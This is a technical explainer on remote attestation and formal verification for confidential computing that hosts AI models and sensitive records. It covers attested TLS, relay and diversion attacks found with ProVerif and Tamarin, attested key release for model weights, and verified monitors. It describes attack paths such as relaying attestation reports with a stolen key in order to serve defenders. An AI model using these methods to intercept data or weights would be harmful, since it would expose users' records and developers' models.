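The hospital cannot inspect the server that will read its records, so it depends on remote attestation, as does the developer before handing over the key to the weights. Researchers have used formal tools to search for ways around this check, and the most serious ones they found involve the link between the attestation report and the user's encrypted connection.

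### One attestation, step by step

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how Cocos AI, a product that runs AI workloads in AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines, attests those machines. It combines the report with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, which makes it an example of attested TLS. With the hospital as the client, the exchange goes like this:

1. The hospital's software generates a 64-byte random number, called a nonce, and sends it in the opening message of a TLS connection.
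2. Software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. It computes a hash, h = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce), where ‖ joins the two values end to end.
4. The hardware copies h into a free field of the report, adds the measurement, the firmware version and the machine's settings, and signs the whole. On AMD servers the security processor signs, and on Intel servers a special enclave does.
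5. The virtual machine puts the report and the public key in a TLS certificate and sends it, with a signature over the handshake that proves it holds the private key.
6. The hospital's software recomputes h and checks the rest of the report.

Step 6 is a list of separate checks, each of which stops a different trick.

| Check | What gets through without it |
|---|---|
| Certificates lead from the signing key to AMD's or Intel's root key | A report that an attacker wrote on an ordinary computer |
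| The firmware is recent enough | A genuine chip whose old firmware has a known flaw |
| The measurement is the expected one | A genuine TEE running another program, such as one that copies the records |
| The settings forbid debugging | A virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor may read |
| h includes the nonce | An old report, recorded before the software changed |
| h includes the public key | Another machine's genuine report, attached to the attacker's own key |
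| The server holds the private key | An attacker who copied a genuine certificate |

An AMD chip's certificate is tied to its firmware version. According to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024), the chip derives its signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from its firmware version, so a chip with old firmware signs with a different key from an updated one. AMD's root key certifies AMD's signing key, which certifies the chip's key. A thief who extracts the chip's key can forge a report that passes every check in the table.

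Vendors have shipped products with some of these checks missing. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report with an empty field where h should be, which removes the protection of both the nonce and the public key. Edgeless Systems disclosed the same month that the policies its Contrast product generated did not catch every substituted program. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list both flaws as critical in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols.

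### Adding the GPU

The processor's report does not cover the GPU. The GPU signs its own report on its firmware and confidential mode, with a key whose certificates lead to NVIDIA. If the hospital did no more than collect both reports, the cloud company could attach an unprotected GPU to the virtual machine and show the hospital a genuine report from a different GPU, and both sets of certificates would be valid.

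The software in the virtual machine can prevent this, because it has just agreed encryption keys with the GPU it will use. It requests a report from that same GPU, checks the report, and refuses to load any weights if the check fails. The hospital doesn't need to see the GPU's report, but it has to know that this checking software is running, so the processor's measurement must cover that software.

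A service can also give the hospital direct evidence by adding the GPU's report to the hash:

h = H(public key ‖ nonce ‖ GPU report)

The hospital can then check both reports and see that the virtual machine's report is linked to this particular GPU. But a malicious program inside the virtual machine could put any genuine GPU report into the hash, so the measurement of the software matters in both designs. When a model runs on eight GPUs, the software has to check all of them, because each one holds part of the weights in plaintext.

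### Where the expected measurement comes from

A measurement is a string of digits, so the hospital needs an expected value to compare it with. The drafts listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* call these expected values reference values, and name manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers. The drafts describe it as unrealistic for every user to judge reports alone, so they assign the job to a verifier. In Cocos AI, the client checks the report itself against a policy file that its user supplies.

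If the developer supplies the reference value, the hospital learns only that the developer is running the program it claims to run. To find out what that program does, someone has to connect the measurement to readable source code. Reproducible builds make this possible because the developer publishes the source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same measurement. Ordinary builds aren't reproducible because compilers add timestamps and file paths, and different versions of a compiler produce different code. The measurement also covers the firmware that starts the virtual machine, which the cloud provider often supplies, so a reproducible application may still start on top of firmware that nobody outside the provider has read.

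Few users would rebuild a program after every update, and a company that releases new versions weekly could secretly give one user a special version. A transparency log addresses this by having the company enter the measurement of every release in a public record that it can add to but not delete from. The hospital's software refuses any measurement that isn't in the record, so a version made to spy on one hospital would have to appear there publicly.

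The log can prove that it contains an entry without sending all its entries. Suppose it has eight entries with hashes h1 to h8. The log hashes them in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is present, the log sends h4, h12 and h5678. The hospital's software computes h34, then h1234, then the root, and compares it with the root that the log has signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with about a million entries needs 20.

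A log makes a bad release visible but doesn't block it, so it deters a company only if somebody examines the entries. The log's operator could also show one root to the hospital and another to everyone else. Auditors guard against this by comparing the roots they receive.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer can use the same checks to protect its model through attested key release. A key service that the developer controls holds the key K that decrypts the weights. When a virtual machine starts, it creates a key pair and sends the service a report that contains the public key and the service's nonce. The service checks the processor's report, the measurement and the evidence about the GPU. If everything passes, it encrypts K with the virtual machine's public key, and the virtual machine decrypts K and then the weights. The cloud company carries these messages but cannot read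 K.

As with the hospital, the report must include the public key. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a genuine report, attach a different public key, and receive K.

A mistake harms the developer more than the hospital. A faulty check on one connection exposes one set of records, but if a key service releases K to the wrong machine even once, the developer permanently loses control of the model. Anyone who can edit the service's list of approved measurements can also obtain the weights, so the list needs as much protection as the key.

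### How tools search for attacks

It is hard to judge by eye whether a protocol resists an attacker who replays, reorders and mixes messages from many connections, so researchers describe the protocol to a program that searches for possible attacks. Two widely used programs, ProVerif and Tamarin, both work in the symbolic model.

In the symbolic model, the attacker controls the network and can read, alter, delay and invent messages. Cryptography is perfect. A signature, for example, obeys one rule:

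verify(sign(m, k), m, pk(k)) = true

Here m is a message, k is a private key and pk(k) is the matching public key. An attacker without k cannot create sign(m, k), but it can copy a signature it has seen.

Researchers write each step of the protocol as a rule and then state the properties it should have. Paradžik and colleagues give a property for the key that protects messages between a virtual machine and AMD's firmware. Simplified, it reads:

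Install(key) at time i and Attacker knows(key) at time j ⇒ Corrupt(key) at some time before j

The property to check is that the attacker can learn the key only by breaking into something that holds it. Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates this property, which would be an attack. If it rules out every such sequence, the property holds for any number of machines and connections. Sometimes the search never ends, and the researchers have to guide it with intermediate results.

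The method finds logical flaws in a protocol's design, according to *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024). It can't find a weak cipher or a programming error. In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) instead used a framework for computer-checked cryptographic proofs.

### What the models found in TDX, CCA and SEV-SNP

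The results of formal verification depend heavily on how much of the system is modelled. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* (Sardar et al.) covers Intel TDX and Arm CCA. Earlier work had modelled only the exchange in which the machine sends its report. When Sardar's team also modelled the machine's initialisation, the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties failed for the trusted computing base (TCB) that Intel claims, so a TDX user would have to trust more components than Intel lists.

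Paradžik and colleagues used Tamarin to analyse AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD's specification doesn't define security properties, so they wrote their own. Their model covers the launch of a virtual machine, attestation, key derivation, swapping memory to disk, and live migration, in which the cloud company moves a running virtual machine to another server. They analysed 114 properties, and Tamarin proved all but five of the 42 that concerned security. Every secrecy and freshness property held, even against an attacker who could break into other virtual machines.

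The five failures occur only if the virtual machine's settings allow migration. They come from the fact that a message between a virtual machine and the firmware isn't tied to a particular server. In the failure that affects attestation, the events run as follows:

1. The hospital's virtual machine, running on server A, asks the firmware for a report.
2. The hypervisor holds the request back and moves the virtual machine to server B.
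3. The hypervisor delivers the request to server B's firmware, which signs a report naming server B.
4. The hospital concludes that its virtual machine was on server B when it asked.

In a related attack that the researchers describe, a dishonest cloud company could run the virtual machine on a server with vulnerable firmware and move it briefly to an up-to-date server whenever it needs a report. Every report would be genuine, but the hospital would wrongly believe that its records were always on the up-to-date server.

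Paradzik's team did not try the attacks on real hardware, because no open-source hypervisor supported migration of these virtual machines at the time. The simplest defence is to reject any report whose settings allow migration. A cloud company that needs migration can have the migration agent, a protected virtual machine that handles the moves, require both servers to have the same firmware version. When the researchers added this requirement to their model, the back-and-forth attack was no longer possible there.

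The model leaves out memory encryption and the reverse map table, so its proofs say nothing about attacks on those.

### Diversion to another machine

The link between the attestation report and the TLS connection has been the weakest part of the procedure. An ordinary website's certificate identifies the server's owner. According to *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), servers using Intel's RA-TLS or an IETF draft called TLS-a send their attestation report in place of that certificate. The hospital then knows that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right software, but not who owns it.

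An attacker who controls the network can exploit this in a diversion attack, which starts the same software on another machine and redirects the hospital's connection there. The measurement matches, the certificates are valid and the key belongs to the machine that answers. In a talk to an IETF group, Sardar (2025) distinguished diversion to another data centre from diversion within the same one.

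If the other machine's TEE works perfectly, the attacker still can't read the records. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only when it leads to a machine that the attacker can physically tamper with. This is realistic because AMD's and Intel's protection against physical attack is limited, and anyone can buy a server. *TEE Anchor* proposes a proof that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation, similar to the ownership statement proposed for Intel platforms. Another remedy is to send both the ordinary certificate and the report.

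*Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) gives the results of formally analyzing a version of RA-TLS, which prepares its attestation report before the connection starts, and TLS-a, which makes its report during the handshake.

| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the report | Holds | Holds |
| The report is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attacker doesn't know the keys that sign the report and the handshake | Holds | Holds |
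| The client knows which server it has reached | Fails | Fails |
| The report belongs to this TLS connection | Fails | Fails |

Sardar also compared five repairs to TLS-a. All five let the client verify which server it had reached, but only one tied the report to the connection's secrets.

### Seven bindings and the relay attack

The last row of the table concerns relay attacks, in which the attacker answers the hospital and passes on a report from a different machine. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif to test seven values that a designer might put in the report to tie it to the connection, and none of them prevented relay attacks. They started from a model that already resists diversion, so the result applies only to relay attacks.

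| What the report contains | What the attacker needs | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | To forward the nonce | Meta's AI service, original design |
| Separate attestation nonce | To forward the nonce | |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | To forward the message | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | To forward the message | |
| Server's public key | The matching private key | |
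| Attestation nonce and public key | The matching private key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | The matching private key | An IETF draft that its authors withdrew in July 2026 |

Four of the seven are weaker because they contain only values sent unencrypted over the network. Without breaking any hardware, an attacker can forward these values to a genuine TEE, collect its report and attach the report to a connection that ends on the attacker's own computer. The other three also contain the server's public key, so the attacker must first obtain the private key, either from the TEE or some other way.

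Suppose an attacker has stolen that key from the virtual machine that serves the hospital. The attacker forwards the hospital's opening message to the virtual machine, receives the certificate and the report, and signs its own handshake with the stolen key. All the hospital's checks pass, so the hospital encrypts its records for the attacker.

The property that fails is that if a client accepts a report ev on a connection with secret x, and a server produced ev on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. TLS creates three secrets that could serve as x and y. The client and server first agree on a shared secret by a Diffie-Hellman exchange. They then derive a key for the rest of the handshake from this secret and their opening messages. After the server has sent its certificate and finished its part of the handshake, they derive another key from the shared secret and everything exchanged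 so far, and use it to encrypt the hospital's records.

Sardar and colleagues propose fixing this by tying the report to the second of these secrets, the handshake key. In the version from Sardar's 2025 talk, the virtual machine computes a value from the handshake secret and puts it in the report, and the hospital repeats the calculation on its side. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the hospital and the virtual machine, each with a different secret, so the values don't match.

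Tying the report to the key that encrypts the records is harder. That key depends on every message up to the end of the server's handshake, including the certificate that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value that can't be computed until the report exists. Sardar and colleagues believe that no design that attests during the handshake can avoid this problem.

### How serious is it?

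Cocos AI acknowledged the problem in February 2026, and the flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in March as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry covers only Cocos AI. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) states that an attacker must first extract the private key, through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions. OSV's description and the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, both list version 0.8.2 as affected, but OSV's machine-readable data lists it as fixed, so a scanner relying on that data would wrongly report that version as safe.

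The main point of dispute is that the attacker must first steal the key. At an IETF meeting in March 2026, recorded in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, one participant asked why the analysis considered a leak of this key and not of others. The objection is reasonable, since an attacker who can read a TEE's memory may be able to read the prompts directly. Sardar answered that a key may leak only briefly, or while someone is loading it into the TEE from outside. Faulty random numbers can also expose a key. Sardar and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. In such cases the attacker has only the key, and a report tied to the connection would still protect the records.

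Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding for similar reasons. They write that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but that a careful design should not rely entirely on one assumption. They planned to adopt the proposed fix and to study attestation after the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its severity score is higher than those of well-known hardware attacks. That comparison is weak because two of the physical attacks on their list have no score, since chip makers treat such attacks as out of scope.

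Other vendors responded in different ways:

- **Confidential Computing Consortium.** It declared its demonstration code vulnerable in July 2026 and archived it five days later.
- **Edgeless Systems.** It published an advisory on relay attacks in July.
- **Privasys.** It moved to attestation after the handshake in September.
- **Meta.** Sardar and colleagues still considered its design vulnerable in September, along with Contrast. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay attack, but had not used formal tools.
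- **Anjuna.** Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argued that the hardware is sound and that only one way of tying reports to connections is broken. Van Lare recommends that machines attest first and receive their secrets afterwards, which Anjuna's own product does. If the sender encrypts those secrets for a key named in the report, this too depends on nobody stealing that key.

### Attesting after the handshake

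Sardar and colleagues urge developers to finish the TLS handshake first and attest afterwards. By then all the connection's secrets exist, so the report can include a value derived from them. The hospital must not send its records until the report has passed its checks. Google, Microsoft and SCONE, a confidential-computing platform, already work this way, according to *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026).

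The client can also repeat the check during a long connection. This matters for AI because a report made during the handshake can't cover later changes, such as a server loading weights or an agent building up context.

Defenders of attestation during the handshake say that it saves a network round trip. Markus Rudy, an engineer who works on Contrast, timed the steps involved. Setting up a connection and producing a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel's TDX, and checking the Intel report took another 340. Opening a network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. The round trip is a small part of the total inside one data centre, though it would take longer between continents.

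The IETF set up a working group called SEAT to standardise attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for formal analysis alongside the specification and requires the protocol to work with TLS 1.3 without changing TLS's messages or key derivation. The proposed repair alters a TLS message, so it is difficult to adopt. A rival draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), keeps attestation inside the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues say it is still vulnerable to relay attacks. In March 2026 the group was still deciding which uses the standard should serve.

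The formal case for attesting afterwards was also incomplete in March, when Sardar said the analysis of the leading draft was ongoing. Jonathan Hoyland of Cloudflare, who had analysed the TLS mechanism that the draft relies on, pointed out that the mechanism doesn't guarantee that all the reports a server sends over one connection come from the same device.

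## What does a security proof of a protected system actually prove?

The protocol tools that found the relay attack assume that a TEE isolates its memory. To check that isolation, researchers write proofs about the monitor, firmware or processor that enforces it. Such a proof has five parts, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose a monitor manages one page of memory and two virtual machines, A and B. A belongs to the hospital, and B belongs to an attacker who also controls the hypervisor.

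| Ingredient | In the toy example |
|---|---|
| Model of the machine | The page has contents and an owner (A, B or nobody). Its owner can read, write or release it, and the hypervisor can assign a free page. |
| Model of the attacker | B and the hypervisor can use these operations in any order, as often as they like. |
| Specification | What each operation should do, for example "release leaves the page blank and without an owner". |
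| Property | B learns nothing about what A wrote. |
| Checking tool | A program that confirms that the property follows from the rest. |

### Two runs that must look the same

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, makes "B learns nothing" precise enough for a program to check. It compares two runs of the system in which everyone performs the same operations but A's secret is different. If B's observations are always identical in the two runs, B cannot learn the secret.

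Suppose the secret is a patient's test result, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the programmer forgot to make the monitor erase released pages.

| Step | Page in run 1 | Page in run 2 | What B observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes the result | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| A releases the page | 1 | 0 | The page is free |
| The hypervisor assigns the page to B | 1 | 0 | B owns the page |
| B reads the page | 1 | 0 | 1 in run 1, 0 in run 2 |

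The runs differ in the last step, so the proof fails. If the monitor erased the page on release, B would read 0 in both runs.

The faulty monitor obeys the rule that only a page's owner may read it, because B owned the page when B read the result. Someone checking access rules one at a time would miss this leak unless they had thought of a rule about erasing, but comparing two runs exposes it without such a rule.

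The table covers only one sequence of operations, but a proof has to cover every sequence. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the usual method, unwinding, which reduces the problem to single steps. The researcher defines when two states count as alike, then shows that any step taken from two alike states leads to two alike states, so sequences of any length preserve the likeness.

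For the toy monitor, call two states alike if the page has the same owner in both and, unless that owner is A, the same contents. The proof then goes through the operations:

1. A reads or writes the page. A owns it, so the contents may differ.
2. A releases the page. Nobody owns it now, so the contents must match. They do if the monitor erases the page, and the proof fails here if it doesn't.
3. The hypervisor assigns the free page. The contents already match and don't change.
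4. B reads, writes or releases the page. B sees the same contents in both runs and so does the same thing.

Much of the work is finding the right definition of "alike". The definition has to cover free pages even though B can't see them. If it required matching contents only when B owns the page, step 3 would fail even for the correct monitor, because the definition would leave out the fact that free pages are blank. A failed proof can therefore mean either a bug in the monitor or a missing fact in the definition.

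The proof assumes that A performs the same operations whatever the secret is. If A released the page only after a positive result, B could learn the result from whether it received the page, and the monitor could not prevent this.

Strict noninterference is also too strong for most services, which have to release some information. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that specifies which information flows are permitted. In its sealed-bid auction example, information may flow from bidders to the server, from the server to a publisher, and from the publisher to the bidders, but never directly from the server to the bidders.

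### From a short specification to the real code

A real monitor has thousands of lines of code, so checking every line against every pair of runs would be very laborious. Researchers instead prove the property for a short specification and then prove refinement, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. For example, if a message queue never exceeds its capacity in the specification, it doesn't in the code either. To prove refinement, researchers relate the code's states to the specification's and show that each step of the code matches zero or more steps of the specification. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports a proof of noninterference done this way for the 8,830 lines of C in seL4, a small operating system kernel.

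Ordinary refinement may not preserve confidentiality, however. Suppose the toy monitor's specification said only that a newly assigned page may contain anything. That specification is secure, because the possible contents don't depend on what A wrote. But the monitor that doesn't erase pages satisfies it, since both 1 and 0 count as "anything", so the refinement proof succeeds even though B still reads the test result. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this problem, usually called the refinement paradox. It arises because refinement checks one run at a time, and each run of the faulty monitor is allowed on its own.

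The security proofs of seL4 and another kernel, CertiKOS, avoid the paradox by using specifications that determine everything the attacker can observe. If the toy specification requires a new page to contain zeros, the faulty monitor no longer satisfies it.

Code can also leak through details that the specification omits. Sun and colleagues found an example in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. When a program sends a message to a full queue, it gets an error, which reveals whether the receiver has been reading its messages. In their specification, sending returns no such error, but the code would still pass a refinement proof that compares only the contents of the queues. They closed the leak by having the system silently drop messages that don't fit, and proved the revised version secure.

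Processors with several cores add another difficulty. In one version of the message code, the kernel adds 1 to a counter, checks whether the sender has permission, and subtracts 1 if not. A refused message leaves the counter unchanged, so the problem doesn't show up in a proof that treats the operation as a single step. But a program on another core can read the counter before the kernel subtracts the 1.

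Compilers can cause leaks too. According to Barthe, mainstream compilers sometimes turn code that takes the same time whatever the key is into code that branches on the key. The compiled program still computes the right answer, so it is correct in the ordinary sense. Researchers have proved that two verified compilers, Jasmin and a slightly modified CompCert, preserve the source code's protection against this kind of leak.

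### The Trusted Abstract Platform

*A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) applied these methods to enclaves. Its Trusted Abstract Platform (TAP) models an idealised processor with just enough operations to create, run, interrupt and destroy enclaves and to sign reports on them. The model records which enclave owns each memory address. Destroying an enclave erases its memory, a step missing from the faulty toy monitor.

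The attacker is any software outside the enclave, including the operating system and hypervisor. It can set the registers to any values, try to read or write any address, change its memory mappings, and launch, interrupt or destroy enclaves. The model allows these actions in any number and order, so it covers any malicious program that uses only these actions.

The researchers wanted to prove secure remote execution. A platform has this property if an enclave on it can behave only in ways its program allows, and an attacker can see only what is on an explicit list. They split it into three properties, each defined by comparing two runs.

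| Property | What may differ | What the two runs share | What must come out the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure measurement | Who built the enclave, and how | The measurement and the inputs | The enclave's starting state and behaviour |
| Integrity | The attacker's actions | The enclave's starting state and inputs | The enclave's later states and its outputs |
| Confidentiality | The enclave's private data | The attacker's starting state and actions, and the permitted observations | Everything the attacker knows |

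If the hospital sends its records to such an enclave, secure measurement means the enclave has the right program, integrity means the operator can influence that program only through its inputs, and confidentiality means the operator learns only what is on the permitted list.

The proof of secure measurement depended on the platform refusing to launch any enclave in which two of the program's addresses refer to the same memory location. Otherwise, an attacker could build two enclaves that have the same measurement but behave differently.

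The team proved integrity against three attackers of increasing strength, but confidentiality held without extra conditions only against the weakest, which computes using the contents of memory outside the enclave. The second attacker also observes the cache, so confidentiality requires the platform to keep the enclave's data and everyone else's in separate parts of the cache. The third can also inspect the tables that map the enclave's memory, so the platform must hide those as well.

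The researchers then modelled two real designs and proved that each operation in them matches one in the TAP. Sanctum, an open research processor from MIT, matched it for all three attackers. Intel's SGX matched it only for the weakest, because an SGX enclave shares the cache with other software and the operating system can inspect the enclave's memory tables. This kind of match, called refinement, preserves confidentiality here because the attacker's own actions and the permitted observations fully determine what the attacker sees.

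These results apply to models of SGX and Sanctum. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual, leaves out memory encryption, and assumes that the measurement is computed correctly. The TAP has a single core that runs one thread at a time. It also assumes that only software can change memory, so it doesn't cover an interposer that discards a write.

### What the methods cost and cover

Proof methods differ in how much of the work people do. The examples in the table concern different systems, so they give only a rough idea of the effort each method takes.

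| Method | How it works | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof assistant | People write the proof and a program checks every step | Sun and colleagues took four weeks to verify a 260-line model of message passing | Any number of steps, and very general properties |
| Automated program verifier | People annotate the model with facts and a solver checks them | Subramanyan and colleagues wrote 935 annotations, which took 260 seconds to check | Any number of steps, if people find the right facts |
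| Symbolic evaluation | A tool runs the model on symbols that stand for all possible values, and a solver looks for values that break a rule | Weerasena and colleagues modelled AMD's SEV in about 1,400 lines | All values, but usually a fixed number of steps |
| Bounded model checking | A tool tries every sequence up to a chosen length | Four steps are enough to find the toy monitor's leak | Nothing beyond the chosen length |

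In the toy example, a bounded check of B's reads that stops after three steps would find no leak, because B first reads the page in the fourth. Bounded checking is therefore good at finding bugs but gives only weak evidence that there are none.

Automatic tools can get around the limit by using the one-step argument from the toy proof. *Sockeye* (2025), a tool for checking hardware configurations, can do this with two copies of a system. It checks that the copies look alike to the attacker after setup, and that any two states that look alike still do after one step. Pairing the copies also lets a tool built to examine single runs check noninterference, and Subramanyan's team used the same method.

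Weerasena and colleagues define confidentiality for SEV by comparing two runs, but the 14 confidentiality properties they list are mostly individual rules. For example, memory encrypted for one virtual machine must not be decrypted with another's key, and secrets must not be visible after a virtual machine is shut down. All 14 passed, but the result covers only the properties on the list. Their check that a virtual machine goes through its launch stages in order covers sequences of only four states.

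Model checkers that explore every reachable state can cover executions of any length, but the number of states can grow too fast to search. Szefer, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Practical and Scalable Security Verification of Secure Architectures*, dealt with this by checking each interaction between components separately. They did not prove that the parts are secure in combination. Their method helps identify what belongs in the TCB, because a designer can remove one assumption at a time and see whether the check still passes.

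### What every proof assumes

A security proof is about a model of the system and cannot show that the model matches the real machine. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP* that a proof still helps evaluators, because they can set aside the verified code and concentrate on the proof's assumptions. In practice, there are four main assumptions.

**Security proofs assume that the hardware is correct.** They normally model a memory cell as changing only when software writes to it. The row-hammer attack breaks this assumption by accessing some cells so often that neighbouring ones flip. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code that the proofs assume are correct. The proofs further assume that devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved, which is a large assumption for an AI service because a GPU is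 such a device.

A refinement proof assumes that the specification is right, so it can't find a mistake that the code and its specification share. Specifications are also hard to read. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. A proof also helps customers only if they run the version it covers. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, seL4's original scheduler leaked information through its choice of which program to run next, so the noninterference proof applies to a version with a modified scheduler.

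A security proof assumes that the tools used to check it are sound, since a bug in the checking program could let a false proof through. The seL4 developers consider this unlikely because only a small part of their proof assistant, Isabelle, must be correct, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. Automated solvers such as Z3, which Subramanyan's team used, give somewhat less assurance.

**A security proof covers only the channels in its model.** If the model has no clock, the proof can't rule out timing leaks. The seL4 confidentiality proof covers information that programs can store and read inside the kernel, but not timing. A proof can include timing if the design is very small. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023), Tan, Biernacki and colleagues did this for a hardware unit that runs no software and handles data that is encrypted everywhere else. They checked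 the circuit design itself and caught the leaks in deliberately flawed versions. Their proof still leaves out power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which an attacker next to the machine could measure.

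## Which monitors, firmware and processor designs have been verified?

Researchers have proved security properties of several monitors since 2017. Some of these proofs cover code that a machine runs, while others cover only a model of the design. Few of the verified versions have reached customers, though Amazon Web Services (AWS) now runs a partly verified monitor beneath its customers' virtual machines.

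### Komodo

The rules for creating and running SGX enclaves are part of the processor, so Intel can change them only by releasing new chips. Intel specified a second version of SGX in October 2014 but three years later had still announced no processor that supported it, according to *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017). *Komodo* uses the processor only to isolate memory, separate privileged from ordinary programs, provide a secret for attestation and supply random numbers. A security monitor, written in assembly language for Arm's TrustZone, does everything else.

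The proof used Dafny, a program verifier that uses the solver Z3. It shows that the code follows its specification and that the specification satisfies noninterference. Even an operating system that works with a malicious enclave learns only why another enclave stopped, what value it returned, and which spare memory pages it holds or has freed. The monitor has 2,710 lines of code, 18,655 lines of proof and 4,446 lines of specification that users have to trust. The work took about two person-years. Adding the main feature of Intel's second version, memory that an enclave can request while running, took six person-months.

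Work on the verified monitor exposed serious bugs in an earlier, unverified one of about 950 lines, which the team had written to get to know the hardware. For example, to create an enclave, the operating system names two free pages, one for the enclave's record and one for its page table. The unverified monitor checked that each page was free but not that the two were different. If the operating system had named the same page twice, the monitor would have used it for both purposes.

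The verified monitor had bugs too, but all were in parts that the team had trusted without proof or had not fully specified. For example, the program that printed the assembly code sometimes named the wrong register. The proof covers only a monitor that runs on a single core. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, which cannot isolate the protected memory, so it did not protect against a hostile operating system. The code repository, Microsoft's *Project Komodo*, is now read-only and unmaintained.

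### Serval and Keystone

Komodo's developers had to write their monitor in a special language. Nelson and colleagues wanted to verify monitors written in ordinary C. Their paper, *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019), presents a framework for building verifiers in Rosette, a language for symbolic evaluation. A researcher writes an interpreter for a processor's instructions, and Rosette turns it into a verifier for programs made of those instructions. Serval can therefore check the compiled binary, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof.

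The team adapted the kernel CertiKOS and Komodo's unverified C prototype to RISC-V and verified both, which took about four person-weeks each. The original Komodo took two person-years, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the team could reuse the original designs and specifications. The Komodo port has 2,310 lines of code and leaves out attestation. A desktop computer checked its proofs in about 13 minutes.

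Serval gains this speed by limiting what it can express. The code must not contain loops of unlimited length, and the researchers could not state the original noninterference properties of either system in Serval. They proved related ones instead, and found that the choice matters. CertiKOS gives a new process the identifier

N × parent's identifier + number of earlier children + 1

where N is the maximum number of children. If N is 10 and the parent is process 2, a child with identifier 24 can work out that the parent already had three children. The original definition allowed this leak, and one of the new ones ruled it out. The researchers fixed it by letting the parent choose the identifier.

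Serval's developers also examined Keystone, an open-source monitor for enclaves on RISC-V that was still in development and had no formal specification. They wrote one, proved safety properties about it, and compared it with Keystone's code by hand. The comparison showed that Keystone let an enclave create further enclaves inside itself, which broke the rule that one enclave must not influence another. It also showed that Keystone performed a complicated check on page tables that its isolation didn't need. Running Serval on the code found two more bugs, a buffer overflow and an invalid shift operation, which affected three of the monitor's calls. Keystone's developers fixed all four problems. Nobody proved that Keystone's code follows the specification, so this work doesn't prove that Keystone is secure.

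Tests written for Serval also found a bug in a formal specification of RISC-V and two in a commercial processor core, although proofs normally assume that both the specification and the processor are correct. One of the processor bugs let any program read the performance counters, which creates a covert channel between programs. The researchers therefore made their monitors save and restore the counters at each context switch. Their proofs do not cover attacks by devices that access memory directly, because RISC-V then had no hardware to block them.

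### SeKVM

Cloud companies run hypervisors that are far larger than these monitors. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, depends on a kernel with millions of lines of code, too many to verify. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University published SeKVM, a version of KVM for Arm processors that is split into two parts. A core of a few thousand lines controls the memory and registers of virtual machines. It runs at a higher privilege level than the rest of Linux, which is treated as untrusted.

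The team used Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, to prove that the core keeps virtual machines' data secret and intact whatever the rest of Linux does. The result therefore holds for the whole hypervisor, even though the proof covers only the core's code. The proof had to allow for intentional releases of data, because virtual machines send encrypted network traffic through the untrusted part. SeKVM shows that a widely used hypervisor can be restructured for verification without losing its features, but the standard Linux kernel does not include it.

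### Arm's Realm Management Monitor

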